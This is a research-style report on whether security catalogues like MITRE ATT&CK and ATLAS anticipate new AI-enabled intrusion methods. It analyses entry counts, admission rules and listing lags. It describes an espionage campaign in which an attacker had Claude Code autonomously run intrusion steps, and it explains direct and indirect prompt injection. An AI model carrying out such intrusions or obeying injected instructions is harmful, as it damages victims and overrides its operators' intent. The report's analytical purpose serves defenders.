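# Can attack taxonomies anticipate new AI-enabled intrusion techniques?

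## What are attack taxonomies, and what would it mean for one to anticipate an attack?

An attack taxonomy, or catalogue, is an organised list of the ways attackers break into computer systems and act once inside. Security teams use it as a shared vocabulary. An analyst investigating a break-in labels each of the attacker's actions with an entry from the catalogue, and a colleague at another company can read the labels and know what happened. Teams also use the entries to check which actions their defences would detect, and to plan exercises in which their own staff play the attacker. The best-known catalogue is ATT&CK (Adversarial Tactics, Techniques, and Common Knowledge), which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, publishes for free.

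MITRE compiles its ATT&CK catalogue mostly from past break-ins, but people use it to prepare for future ones. A company that plans its defences around the catalogue assumes that future attacks will resemble the listed ones, and so does a laboratory that works through the entries to test whether an AI model could help a criminal. To judge that assumption, we need to know what an entry contains and how it gets into the catalogue, and to decide what would count as anticipating an attack.

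### The levels of a catalogue

In March 2016 John Podesta, a senior figure in the US Democratic Party, received an email that looked like a notice from Google. According to MITRE, the message told him that his password had been stolen and asked him to change it. He fell for it, and the attackers got his password and his email.

ATT&CK has four levels for describing such an event. A tactic is the attacker's immediate goal at one stage, and a technique is a general method of reaching it; MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* sum these up as the "why" and the "how". A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique. A procedure is one concrete way in which a particular attacker or program carried the method out. An analyst might label the Podesta break-in like this:

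| What the attackers did (procedure) | Tactic | Technique | Sub-technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent Podesta a false Google notice with a link | Initial Access | Phishing | Spearphishing Link |
| Logged in to his account with the stolen password | Initial Access | Valid Accounts | Cloud Accounts |
| Gathered the messages in his mailbox | Collection | Email Collection | Remote Email Collection |
| Moved the messages to their own machines | Exfiltration | Depends on the channel | Depends on the channel |

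The gap in the last row is deliberate. *MITRE ATT&CK*, the design paper by Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018, revised March 2020), warns analysts against assuming a technique that a report does not state. If the evidence supports only the broader label, the analyst assigns only that label. Assigning entries to observed actions is called mapping, and it involves more judgement than is apparent from a finished table.

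Before the 2015 attack on Ukraine's electricity supply, the group that MITRE calls Sandworm Team got into many of its victims' IT systems with Microsoft Office files attached to emails, according to a copy of the relevant entry at Y-Security (2020), a security firm. The tactic and technique are the same as in Podesta's case, but the sub-technique (Spearphishing Attachment) and the procedure are different.

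The tactic can change even when the action stays the same. An intruder might delete files to avoid detection or to harm the victim, and Strom and colleagues put the two under different entries for that reason. One procedure can also fall under several entries. In their example, an attacker uses the PowerShell scripting tool to insert code into a running program and thereby read stored passwords, which falls under three entries.

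Until 2020, ATT&CK had only techniques, some very broad and some describing a single narrow behaviour. MITRE then added sub-techniques to even them out, so the numbers of entries before and after the change are not directly comparable.

### ATT&CK and its neighbours

ATT&CK began as an aid to experiments. In 2010 MITRE set up a research environment on part of its own corporate network, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to catch them. The teams needed a common list of what attackers did, and MITRE produced the first version in September 2013, for Windows networks only. According to Strom and colleagues, the teams measured success mainly by asking "How well are we doing at detecting documented adversary behavior?" MITRE built the list so that defenders could practise against behaviour that was already documented, and the idea that it might also be used to forecast unknown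 behaviour came from elsewhere.

MITRE released ATT&CK to the public in May 2015 and later extended it to other operating systems, mobile devices, cloud services and industrial control systems. People usually picture it as a matrix, with tactics as columns and techniques as cells. The main part, which covers company networks, now has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to the October count in MITRE's *Updates* (2026). Each entry has an identifier, a description and usually examples of real use, detection advice and countermeasures.

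Strom and colleagues call ATT&CK a mid-level model, between descriptions of an attack's broad phases and databases of individual software flaws. Defenders can't learn what to look for from the broad phases, or what an attacker would want with a flaw from a database of flaws. Several other catalogues cover the levels above and below ATT&CK.

The Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin introduced in 2011, divides an intrusion into seven phases in a fixed order. The Portland State University course page *Adversary Models* lists them as reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. In this model, a defender who blocks any phase stops the attack. ATT&CK's tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion can skip some and return to others.

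CAPEC (Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification) lists patterns of attack against software. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of software flaw that make such attacks possible. MITRE maintains both, and Strom and colleagues refer readers to them for a fuller account of how software can fail, since ATT&CK is not meant to provide one.

ATLAS is MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes it as a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and countermeasures for attacks on AI-enabled systems, which older security models do not fully capture. Much of its structure comes from ATT&CK, with AI systems as the target. For example, under Initial Access, MITRE defines the attacker's goal in ATLAS as getting into the AI system. ATLAS also has a looser standard of evidence than ATT&CK,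 and MITRE's *Updates* (2025) include a grade, "Feasible", for techniques that have worked only in research.

### What gets an entry

A catalogue's admission rule is the evidence its maintainers require before they add an entry. ATT&CK's rule largely determines whether it can list an attack before that attack occurs.

In the 2020 text of the design paper, most of the material came from public reports of incidents, chiefly the work of "advanced persistent threats", the trade's name for capable groups that pursue chosen targets over a long time. MITRE also drew on offensive research: attack methods that researchers had published and that red teams (people who play the attacker in an exercise) were using. Real attackers had picked up such published methods before. Strom and colleagues sorted the evidence into four grades:

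- Reported: public sources describe real attackers using the behaviour.
- Reported, non-public: the evidence of use is private, but the method itself is publicly known.
- Underreported: attackers are probably using it, but for some reason nobody reports it, or the evidence is only circumstantial.
- Unreported: no source, public or private, shows anyone using it in an attack.

The fourth grade allowed MITRE to admit an unreported method at its discretion if the method looked useful and attackers seemed likely to adopt it. Such an entry might predate the first malicious use.

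By July 2026, MITRE's written rules no longer allowed that route. MITRE's *Contribute*, the page for people who want to propose entries, excludes "hypothetical techniques, lab-only proofs of concept" and behaviour that only red teams have shown. Contributors must supply evidence that real adversaries used the method and explain how it differs from what ATT&CK already describes.

It is unclear how firm the change is. In August 2026, MITRE's FAQ still stated that the catalogue also uses public research on new techniques that are close to what adversaries commonly do, because attackers often adopt them quickly. The contribution page itself recommends the old design paper. This text may be out of date, or MITRE's staff may still use some of their old discretion. The safest way to read the historical record is to expect a real attack behind a recent entry, but to allow that an older one may rest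 on research alone.

Under either wording, ATT&CK can seldom list a new method before someone uses it in an attack. A defender has to notice the attack, and the evidence has to reach MITRE, which publishes changes about twice a year. Any ability to anticipate attacks must therefore come mainly from the breadth of ATT&CK's existing entries. For example, the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application covers attacks through a flaw in any program that outsiders can reach over a network, including programs nobody has written yet.

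MITRE partly chooses how broad its entries are. When a new behaviour turns up, it can create a technique, add a sub-technique or widen an existing entry. Strom and colleagues list considerations for this choice, including what the behaviour achieves, how an attacker performs it, and whether defenders would need different means to detect or prevent it. In their examples, Process Injection, in which an attacker runs code inside a running legitimate program, got its own entry because its core behaviour was distinct from related methods. MITRE instead described SQL injection, a very common way of passing commands to a database through a badly secured website, under Exploit Public-Facing Application, because its many versions call for much the same detection and repairs.

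According to its contribution page, MITRE does not create a new entry if an existing one covers an example. This policy keeps the catalogue manageable, but it also means that much new behaviour is recorded under existing entries, so a count of new entries will miss it.

### AI as tool, target and intruder

AI can enter an attack in three roles, and the catalogues treat them differently.

In the simplest case, a person runs the break-in and uses an AI model for some of the work. ATT&CK has a sub-technique for this named Artificial Intelligence, filed under Obtain Capabilities. Its text, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *T1588.007*, covers attackers who get access to tools such as large language models and use them to research a target, draft phishing messages in several languages, or write and refine malicious scripts. The first example in Y-Security's *T1588.007 Artificial Intelligence*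 (2024) is Contagious Interview, a group that appears to have used AI to make images and other content for its campaigns.

AI can also be the target of an attack, and ATLAS covers such attacks. In one ATLAS technique, described in MITRE's *Data from AI Services*, an attacker with access to a victim's internal AI assistant uses it to collect confidential information. The assistant may have access to data that the person using it does not. The attacker does not need to use any AI of their own.

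The third role is the acting intruder. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) describe an attacker that their employer, the AI company Anthropic, labels GTG-1002. Anthropic reported the attacker's espionage campaign in November 2025. The attacker built scaffolding, meaning code and tools that let a model act over many steps, around Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The model then ran commands itself, examined the results and decided what to do next.

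Whether a model is a tool or the intruder depends on who does the orchestration, which means choosing, ordering and running the steps of the attack. A person who asks a chatbot for a script still does all of it. GTG-1002 handed much of it to the model. Many cases will fall between these two. Both roles count as AI-enabled intrusion, a break-in in which a model helps to prepare, direct or carry out the attack. The term does not cover a human who breaks into an AI system by ordinary means.

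### Three tests of anticipation

"The catalogue anticipated this attack" can mean at least three things.

The weakest standard is fit, which means that an entry describes the attack. Foresight also requires that the entry existed before the attack's first known malicious use. Usefulness is a separate standard, which an entry meets if it would have helped someone detect the attack, stop it or test for it.

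An intrusion can easily fit a taxonomy if the label is broad enough. Strom and colleagues expect tactics to stay fairly stable because attackers' goals seldom change, so almost any intrusion will fit at that level. A match with a sub-technique is more informative, so a claim of fit means little unless it specifies the level.

Testing whether a taxonomy anticipated an attack means comparing the date of the relevant entry with the date the method was first used, and both dates can mislead. The first known use is only the earliest that anyone has found. If investigators find an older case, that can turn a pass into a failure, but hardly ever the reverse. MITRE also rewrites its entries. Its *Phishing* entry for spearphishing links now includes "device code phishing", in which the victim types a code into a genuine-looking authorisation page and so grants the attacker access, but the entry's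 creation date does not show when MITRE added this passage. A fair test would use the wording in force at the time of the attack.

Usefulness depends on what a defender can see and do. Valid Accounts fits the second step of the Podesta break-in well, but a thief with the right password looks much like the account's owner. Strom and colleagues concede that a login alone would rarely justify an alert and that an analyst needs context. They say the same of a routine Windows command that displays network settings. Attackers run it to learn where they are on the network, but technicians also run it throughout the day, so an alert for every use would be worthless.

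The entry for AI as a tool shows more clearly that an entry can fit an attack without being useful. Suppose that in 2025 a criminal asked a chatbot to write a convincing message to a company's accounts department. The sub-technique Artificial Intelligence describes exactly this. Y-Security's copy dates the entry's creation to 11 March 2024, before the attack, but the entry hardly foresaw the method, because under the admission rule somebody had probably misused AI in this way already. The entry gives the company under attack almost no help. MITRE writes in it that the technique "cannot be easily mitigated with preventive controls", because it happens outside anything the company defends. The conversation with the chatbot takes place on somebody else's computers. Glexia, a security company, notes that the entry has no official detection text either, only a link to a related detection strategy.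 The company might still catch the message when it arrives, but it could have learned to look for such messages from the phishing entries.

An AI developer is better placed because it can watch how people use its models. Guru and colleagues based their study on 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The third test therefore needs to name a defender, because the company whose model the attacker used can sometimes see behaviour that the victim cannot.

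Even where an entry comes with good advice, a nominal defence against it is a weak guarantee. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Blog Posts* describe a case study of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group, in which detection rules covered a high share of the relevant techniques but still had gaps in how well they would catch the behaviour. A technique may have many procedures, and an organisation can count the whole technique as covered when its rule catches only one of them.

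### Five kinds of novelty

Attacks can also be new in different ways, and "new" here means new to the catalogue. Five kinds cover most cases:

- A new goal is an aim that no tactic covers. ATT&CK dealt almost entirely with theft of information until 2019, when MITRE added the tactic Impact for attacks that destroy, alter or block access to data, such as ransomware.
- A new technique is a new method of reaching a listed goal. Query Public AI Services, which SCYTHE, a security company, picks out among the additions of April 2026, names something attackers could not do until such services existed.
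- A new variant is a new form of a listed method, as device code phishing is of the spearphishing link.
- A new target is a listed method on new technology. In October 2025 MITRE added techniques for cloud databases and for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, as reported in ThaiCERT's *MITRE Releases ATT&CK Framework Version 18 with Enhanced Threat Detection* (2025).
- A new combination consists of listed steps that an attacker chains or paces in a new way, as GTG-1002 did by letting a model run one step after another.

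The boundaries between these kinds of novelty are not sharp. A query to a public AI service could count as a new technique, or as an old habit, looking things up, applied to a new target. Changes to the catalogue don't reliably show which kind of novelty is involved either. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). This added a tactic to the catalogue, but attackers were already hiding from defences and disabling them.

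Some kinds of novelty are harder to fit into the catalogue than others. A new variant will usually fit an existing technique, if not a sub-technique. A new goal does not fit any existing tactic, the highest level of the catalogue. MITRE added the Impact tactic to cover destructive attacks, for example, but such attacks were already under way by then. A new combination is hard to record because the matrix has cells for individual actions but not for their order, their speed or who chooses them. Guru and colleagues could map every action they observed to ATT&CK as it then stood. GTG-1002's 30 techniques across 13 tactics looked much like the record of dozens of less dangerous attackers, and ATT&CK had no identifier for the autonomous orchestration that set it apart.

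## How many of the techniques added each year are new attacker behaviour?

Most of the entries that MITRE added to ATT&CK in the year to October 2026 were new to the catalogue but not to attackers. Counting each year's additions would be the simplest way to estimate how often attackers do something new, but the count would include these entries. In October 2024 MITRE counted 203 techniques and 453 sub-techniques for company networks, 656 entries in all. Two years later the total was 706, about 8% more.

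### The size of the catalogue

MITRE numbers its releases and publishes a count with each one. The table covers Enterprise, the part of ATT&CK for company networks, and skips several releases.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Total | Change since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v7, July 2020 | 156 | 272 | 428 | |
| v14, October 2023 | 201 | 424 | 625 | +197 |
| v16, October 2024 | 203 | 453 | 656 | +31 |
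| v18, October 2025 | 216 | 475 | 691 | +35 |
| v19, April 2026 | 222 | 475 | 697 | +6 |
| v20, October 2026 | 227 | 479 | 706 | +9 |

The catalogue's growth has slowed. It gained about 60 entries a year between July 2020 and October 2023, roughly half that in each of the next two years, and 15 in the year to October 2026. It seems unlikely that attackers came up with so much less new behaviour in that last year, when Anthropic reported that an AI agent had run much of an espionage campaign. There are several reasons not to treat the number of new entries as a measure of new attacker behaviour.

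One reason the catalogue grows is that MITRE reorganises it. The largest jump came in 2020, when MITRE replaced 266 techniques with 156 techniques and 272 sub-techniques, according to its *Updates July 2020* (2020). The number of entries rose by 61% because of this reorganisation, not because of new attacker behaviour. For example, MITRE created the technique Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism "to consolidate similar behaviors" that get round a computer's limits on who may act as administrator.

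The smaller parts of ATT&CK have grown in the same way. In April 2026 MITRE introduced sub-techniques for industrial control systems. The number of entries rose from 83 to 97, but nine older techniques had only become sub-techniques. Default Credentials, for example, became a form of the new technique Insecure Credentials. The list for mobile devices grew by one technique between April and October 2026 because MITRE brought back Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, last seen in v11.

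Net growth can also hide change. Enterprise had 475 sub-techniques both before and after the April 2026 release, although the release added 14 and removed 14. New behaviour also leaves the count unchanged when MITRE records it under an existing entry, as with device code phishing.

Between v16 and v20, ATT&CK's lists of software and groups grew faster than its list of methods. The software that MITRE records attackers using on company networks rose 19%, from 710 items to 842, and the number of groups rose 12%. We would expect this if the new groups and software mostly used familiar methods. But it is weak evidence that they did, because MITRE's preference for existing entries would produce the same pattern even if the new attackers were fairly inventive.

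To find out how much of the growth is new behaviour, someone has to read the entries.

### What MITRE added in April 2026

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog* compares v18 with v19 entry by entry. It lists 23 added entries and 17 revoked ones, which MITRE withdrew and replaced with others. The difference is the net gain of six shown in the table.

Most of this turnover came from MITRE splitting Defense Evasion into Stealth, which covers methods of hiding, such as disguising a malicious file as a harmless one, and Defense Impairment, which covers methods of damaging the defences themselves, such as switching off antivirus software. According to D3 Security's guide *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28*, most of the affected techniques kept their identifiers and changed only their tactic. A few were moved to other tactics, such as Lateral Movement, which covers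 going from one machine to another.

Even entries that kept their identifiers can appear to have changed more than they did. MITRE raised Rootkit, the entry about software that hides an intruder's presence, from version 1.3 to 2.0, which its release notes count as a major version change. The description stayed the same, and apart from some housekeeping, only the tactic's name changed.

MITRE's definition of a new object is one "only present in the new release". This is a statement about records, so a renamed entry with a new identifier qualifies. A more informative sorting needs at least four classes:

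- Moved or renamed: the entry replaces a single older one and covers much the same behaviour.
- Split or merged: the entry combines older entries, groups them under a heading or takes over part of one.
- Old behaviour listed late: attackers had done this for years, but it had no entry of its own.
- New behaviour: no older entry described the method, and the evidence of its use is recent.

Sorted this way, the 23 additions look like this:

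| Class | Entries added in v19 | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Moved or renamed | Impersonation; Email Spoofing; six entries on tampering with logs or with the displays of security tools; Disable or Modify System Firewall, with its forms for cloud and network devices; Safe Mode Boot; Downgrade Attack; Prevent Command History Logging | 14 |
| Split or merged | Disable or Modify Tools; Windows Host Firewall; Exploitation for Defense Impairment; Social Engineering | 4 |
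| Old behaviour listed late | Query Public AI Services; Generate Content and its two sub-techniques | 4 |
| New behaviour | Invisible Unicode | 1 |

The 14 moved entries are easy to classify because the changelog names the entry that each one replaces. Some kept their old descriptions. Clear Windows Event Logs, in which an intruder erases a computer's record of what happened on it, has the same text under its old and new identifiers. A company that already detects this would have seen a gap appear in its coverage chart in April 2026, even though neither the attackers' behaviour nor its detection rule had changed. It would have had to relabel the rule to close the gap.

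Four of the entries split or merge older ones. Disable or Modify Tools replaces three older entries, one of which had the same name. Windows Host Firewall covers part of the old firewall entry, and both list the command line, the Windows Registry and the Control Panel as ways to change the settings.

Exploitation for Defense Impairment covers attacks on flaws in security software. MITRE seems to have created it by splitting an older technique, Exploitation for Defense Evasion, when it split the tactic. Rees's *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix* shows the older technique's identifier, T1211, now attached to Exploitation for Stealth. The only incident report cited in the new entry dates from August 2023, so the behaviour was hardly new in any case.

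Social Engineering, which means manipulating people into helping the attacker, is among the oldest attack methods. It was added as a technique to serve as the parent of Impersonation and Email Spoofing, and it is in the Stealth column because those two sub-techniques came from Defense Evasion. Its description is broader than theirs and includes calls to help desks and requests to approve payments, so a sorter could reasonably call it old behaviour listed late rather than a reorganisation of existing entries. It would not count as new behaviour under any sensible rule.

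Invisible Unicode is the best candidate for new attacker behaviour. Unicode assigns a number to every written character, and some of its characters are stored in a file but don't appear on screen. Attackers encode malicious instructions in these characters, so a person reviewing the file sees blank space. Every source that MITRE cites for the entry dates from 2025, including a report on GlassWorm, a self-spreading program that reached a marketplace for software extensions. Some of the sources discuss text hidden in an email or document for an AI system to read.

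Even so, this is a new variant of a listed method. ATT&CK already had a broad technique for disguising code, Obfuscated Files or Information. It also had an entry for a related trick, Right-to-Left Override, in which an invisible character reverses the text after it to disguise a file's name. The dates show when researchers wrote about the method, not when attackers first tried it.

### Are the April AI entries new actions?

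D3 Security counts two AI-enabled techniques in the April release, Query Public AI Services and Generate Content. The second has two sub-techniques, one for written material and one for audio, images and video. On a quick reading, these four entries seem to show attackers behaving in new ways because of AI.

One way to test whether a technique is new behaviour is to remove AI from its description and see how much of the action remains. For Generate Content, nearly all of it does. MITRE defines the technique as making material to support an operation, and says attackers may produce it themselves, buy it from others or use AI tools. The sub-technique for written material covers phishing messages, invented job advertisements and forged documents, whether or not a machine wrote them, so it would include the false Google notice sent to Podesta. Attackers were doing all of this long before MITRE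 added a separate technique for it in April 2026.

The sub-technique for audio and video is harder to classify. Retouched photographs and forged identity papers are old, and an impostor could always put on a voice over the telephone. But the description also covers changing a voice or face during a live conversation, and few criminals could have appeared in a video call with a particular executive's face before AI tools made it practical. If MITRE had given this its own entry, there would be a good case for calling it new behaviour. MITRE instead grouped it with fake profile pictures, and the entry as a whole belongs with the old behaviour. The entry's references include a 2022 Europol report on deepfakes.

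Query Public AI Services is hard to see as a new action. An attacker asks a public chatbot who works at a target, what technology it uses and which companies it deals with. The method requires AI, but an attacker could seek all of this information without AI. ATT&CK already had techniques for gathering most of it, such as Gather Victim Org Information and Search Open Websites/Domains, and the 2024 sub-technique Artificial Intelligence even covered the method. The new entry refers readers to that sub-technique for obtaining AI tools, so MITRE has partly split the older entry into obtaining the tools and using them. Someone sorting the entries could therefore count Query Public AI Services as a split.

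The case for this entry is that defenders can use it, even though the behaviour is not new. MITRE stresses in its description that attackers can use AI services to gather and analyse public information "at scale". A criminal who had time to study one company might now study hundreds, and a large enough change in scale may matter more to a victim than a new trick. The evidence is also in a different place, with the company that runs the chatbot. Such differences are good grounds for a separate entry under the considerations that Strom and colleagues list.

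Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) argues that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper while "the underlying actions remain the same". This is about right for the April entries, and the most likely exception is live video. The company also writes that MITRE focuses on behaviour rather than particular tools. Generate Content follows that principle, since AI is only one way to do it, but Query Public AI Services does not follow it very well, because the tool is in the name.

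### What MITRE added in October 2026

The v20 release is simpler to count because MITRE revoked no Enterprise techniques in it. The net gain of five techniques and four sub-techniques is therefore also the number of additions. MITRE describes some of the techniques as "AI-focused and AI-enabled", which presumably distinguishes attacks on AI from attacks that use it.

Rees marks Direct Prompt Injection, Indirect Prompt Injection and Anti-Automation Evasion as new techniques, the last with two sub-techniques. Two more new sub-techniques belong to the existing techniques Stage Capabilities (putting material in place for an attack) and Disable or Modify Tools, which brings the count to seven. By elimination, the other two additions are full techniques. They match the removal of data by AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, both described in a Japanese news report by 三村 (2026), *MITRE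 ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*.

| Entries added in v20 | Number | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Direct Prompt Injection; Indirect Prompt Injection | 2 | New behaviour |
| Removal of data by AI agents | 1 | New behaviour, if the agent is the victim's |
| Anti-Automation Evasion and its two sub-techniques | 3 | Probably old behaviour listed late |
| Theft of app-specific passwords | 1 | Undecided |
| One sub-technique each of Stage Capabilities and Disable or Modify Tools | 2 | Undecided |

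Prompt injection means giving an AI model text that it treats as instructions, against its operators' wishes. The attacker can enter the text directly or, in indirect prompt injection, leave it somewhere the model will read it, such as a web page or an email. The danger grows with what the model can do. For example, an assistant that can open files and send messages may do so on the attacker's instructions.

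Prompt injection seems different enough to count as a new technique by MITRE's own criteria of method and detection. The main argument for calling it new is that it can't exist without an AI model to instruct. One could argue that it is the same idea as SQL injection applied to a new target, and MITRE never gave SQL injection its own technique. But the usual fixes for SQL injection keep data and commands apart, and language models take in both as text. Defenders also have to look for sentences in plain language, which can be phrased in endless ways.

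However, MITRE already had an entry for prompt injection in ATLAS that described both the direct and the indirect form. In August 2026, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to use the indirect form against AI agents. In the same month, *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) described a ranking by OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, that kept prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language models even though there had been few incidents. So "new behaviour" in the table means behaviour that was new to ATT&CK and fairly recent among attackers, but already familiar to people who followed AI security.

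Much the same applies to data theft by AI agents, but the class depends on whose agent it is. If the attacker uses the victim's own assistant to send the data out, the method had no counterpart before companies gave such assistants access to their files. ATLAS already covers the related case in which an attacker uses a victim's assistant to collect data. If the agent is the attacker's, this is ordinary theft with a new tool, in the same class as Query Public AI Services.

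App-specific passwords give account access to older programs that cannot handle multi-factor login, the extra check many services require after a password. A thief who gets one can skip that check, which is why 三村 describes the technique as a way round it. The passwords have existed for many years, and ATT&CK has long covered the theft of other credentials. We would need dated incidents to determine whether attackers had only recently begun to target app-specific passwords.

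Anti-Automation Evasion is the hardest to judge from its name. ATT&CK's Debugger Evasion covers avoiding the tools analysts use to examine a program, so by analogy the new technique should cover getting past controls that block automated programs, such as the picture puzzles websites use to check that a visitor is human. Criminals have defeated those puzzles for many years with software and cheap human labour. If that reading is right, the behaviour is old, although AI agents that browse the web may have given MITRE a reason to list it now.

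In the new AI entries, MITRE mostly described AI as a tool for familiar preparation in April and as a target mostly in October. Neither release added a technique in which an AI model directs an intrusion. MITRE did record an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure in v20, but it did so as a campaign, which describes a particular operation and does not add a technique.

### How far the count depends on the sorter

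Across the two releases, MITRE added 32 entries that count as new under its own definition. The sorting above classes four of them, one in eight, as new behaviour. Another careful reader could arrive at a different number.

| Release | Entries added | Strict count of new behaviour | Middle count | Generous count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v19 | 23 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| v20 | 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 32 | 0 | 4 | 14 |

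The strict count treats a familiar aim pursued with a new tool, or against a new target, as old behaviour. By that standard, Invisible Unicode is just another disguise and prompt injection is just another way to slip in commands. Almost any attack would count as old, because most new attacks resemble an earlier one if described generally enough. The generous count accepts as new all four AI-related entries from April, Invisible Unicode, and everything from October, including the entries whose history is uncertain, so it is best read as an upper limit.

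Eighteen of the 32 entries move, divide or group older material, so classifying them takes little judgement. The changelog lists a single predecessor for 14 of the 18. More than half of the year's additions therefore do not count as new attacker behaviour under any of the three standards. The disagreement is over the remaining 14 entries, and mainly over whether using a new tool counts as a new action.

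These proportions may not hold for other years. MITRE divided a tactic in 2026, which inflated the number of old entries, but it does not do this in every release. In October 2025, ThaiCERT reported additions for newer kinds of infrastructure and for ransomware preparation, so the share of new variants and targets might be higher for that release. The release also included older behaviour. For example, Delay Execution, which covers malicious programs that wait before they act, was still at version 1.0, and its references go back to a 2016 analysis.

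MITRE's choices affect the number of entries even for behaviour that everyone would call new. It made direct and indirect prompt injection two separate techniques. If it had created one parent technique with two sub-techniques, as it did for Generate Content, the same behaviour would have added three entries instead of two.

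## How long after an attack method first appears does it get an entry?

Many of the entries MITRE added in 2026 describe methods attackers had used for years. A method's lag is the time between its first known malicious use and its entry in a catalogue. For five of the six methods traced here, the lag was between about four months and about three years. The sixth method's lag was far longer, because ATT&CK had no entry for encrypting or destroying a victim's data until 2019.

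### Destructive attacks had no tactic until 2019

MITRE added the tactic Impact, with 14 techniques, on 30 April 2019. Tripwire (2019), a security company, lists Data Destruction, Disk Structure Wipe and Data Encrypted for Impact among them. The last covers ransomware, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment to restore them.

Attackers were already using these methods before 2019. The first known ransomware dates from 1989, when its author mailed it to victims on floppy disks. In 2012, a year before MITRE wrote the first version of ATT&CK, attackers used a program called Shamoon to wipe tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco. The destructive programs WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world in 2017.

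An analyst mapping NotPetya in 2018 could label how it spread but not the damage it did. The entry for deleting files applied only to intruders covering their tracks. Peltokangas (2019), in *Verodin Release Update*, welcomed the technique Data Encrypted for Impact because no earlier one had adequately described what ransomware does.

The gap came from ATT&CK's original scope. Security specialists usually want to protect the confidentiality, integrity (nobody has tampered with it) and availability of information. According to Strom and colleagues, the older tactics covered attackers who wanted to breach confidentiality, and ended with collecting and stealing information. The matrix had no final tactic for attackers who only wanted to break things. Meanwhile, ransomware had grown over a decade from an annoyance to a major crisis (Security Boulevard, 2020).

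This is awkward for the claim by Strom and colleagues that tactics stay fairly stable because attackers' goals seldom change. ATT&CK had nine tactics when MITRE released it in 2015 and has 15 now. The six additions came about as follows:

- MITRE separated Collection from Exfiltration, because gathering data and removing it are different actions that defenders can detect in different places.
- In April 2018 MITRE added Initial Access, partly to take in material from PRE-ATT&CK, a separate catalogue of attackers' preparations.
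- Impact followed in 2019.
- Reconnaissance and Resource Development replaced the rest of PRE-ATT&CK in October 2020.
- The split of Defense Evasion in April 2026 added one more.

None of these changes records a goal that was new to attackers. So the claim holds up fairly well as a statement about attackers, but it doesn't show that the list of tactics is complete. For nearly four years after the public release, it would have been wrong to infer from the list's stability that it covered every goal. Strom and colleagues allow for this, since they expect new tactics to cover "existing, but uncategorized" goals as well as new ones. Impact was an existing goal, which criminals had pursued long before the catalogue included it.

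### Forged sign-in tokens

Many companies let staff log in once to use email, file storage and other services. The company's sign-in server confirms each person's identity by issuing a token, a short, digitally signed statement. SAML (Security Assertion Markup Language) is a common format for these tokens. The email service checks the signature without receiving a password. An advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that this arrangement depends on trust in the company's sign-in systems. An attacker who steals the signing key can forge tokens in anyone's name.

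Reiner's *Golden SAML* described this attack on 21 November 2017 for the security company CyberArk, which also released a tool that carried it out. The attack became famous three years later through the SolarWinds break-ins. The attackers had hidden malicious code in updates to Orion, SolarWinds' program for managing organisations' networks. About 18,000 customers were affected, but the attackers broke further into a much smaller number, according to the copy of MITRE's campaign entry in Y-Security's *SolarWinds Compromise* (2023). In some of these networks, they obtained the signing key and forged tokens to reach email and other cloud services. The US and British governments blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

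MITRE created the SAML Tokens sub-technique of *Forge Web Credentials* (2020) on 17 December 2020, just over three years after Reiner's demonstration of the method. The entry came only four days after the US government ordered its civilian agencies to disconnect affected Orion products. However, Schneier on Security's *NSA on Authentication Hacks (Related to SolarWinds Breach)* quotes an NSA advisory that dates malicious use of the method to at least 2017, before the SolarWinds breach.

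MITRE could have listed Golden SAML sooner, because its rules at the time still let it list methods from published research before any known attack. Golden SAML seems a strong candidate for early listing, since it had a public write-up and a working tool and gave access to some of the most widely used cloud services. Yet MITRE listed it only after a major espionage campaign. This is one case, but it suggests that defenders could not count on MITRE to list methods early.

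SolarWinds led to other additions too. The attackers got past the extra login check on one email system by using a stolen secret key to generate a cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a browser logged in. MITRE created an entry for forged web cookies on the same day as the one for tokens. In a third method, the intruder changes the victim's settings so that its systems trust a signing key the intruder owns. To cover this, MITRE widened an older technique, Group Policy Modification, into Domain Policy Modification and moved the old description into a sub-technique. The release had five additions related to these changes, one of which was the old Group Policy Modification text under a new identifier.

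### How analysts relabelled SolarWinds

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published several accounts of the campaign and described the forged tokens differently in each. Its first alert, *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, explained the forging in ordinary prose, and none of the 19 ATT&CK techniques and sub-techniques it lists covers it. *Detecting Post-Compromise Threat Activity in Microsoft Cloud Environments* (2021), published on 8 January, used the researchers' name, "Golden" SAML, but the only ATT&CK label near its description of the forging was a tactic. The specific ATT&CK label appeared in March, in CISA's *SolarWinds and Active Directory/M365 Compromise* (2021).

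| Date | Source | ATT&CK label for the forged tokens |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | NSA, quoted by Schneier on Security | Private Keys, a form of Unsecured Credentials, for the theft of the signing key |
| December 2020, revised January 2021 | CISA | None |
| 8 January 2021 | CISA | Lateral Movement (tactic only), for the step the tokens made possible |
| 17 March 2021 | CISA | Forge Web Credentials: SAML Tokens |

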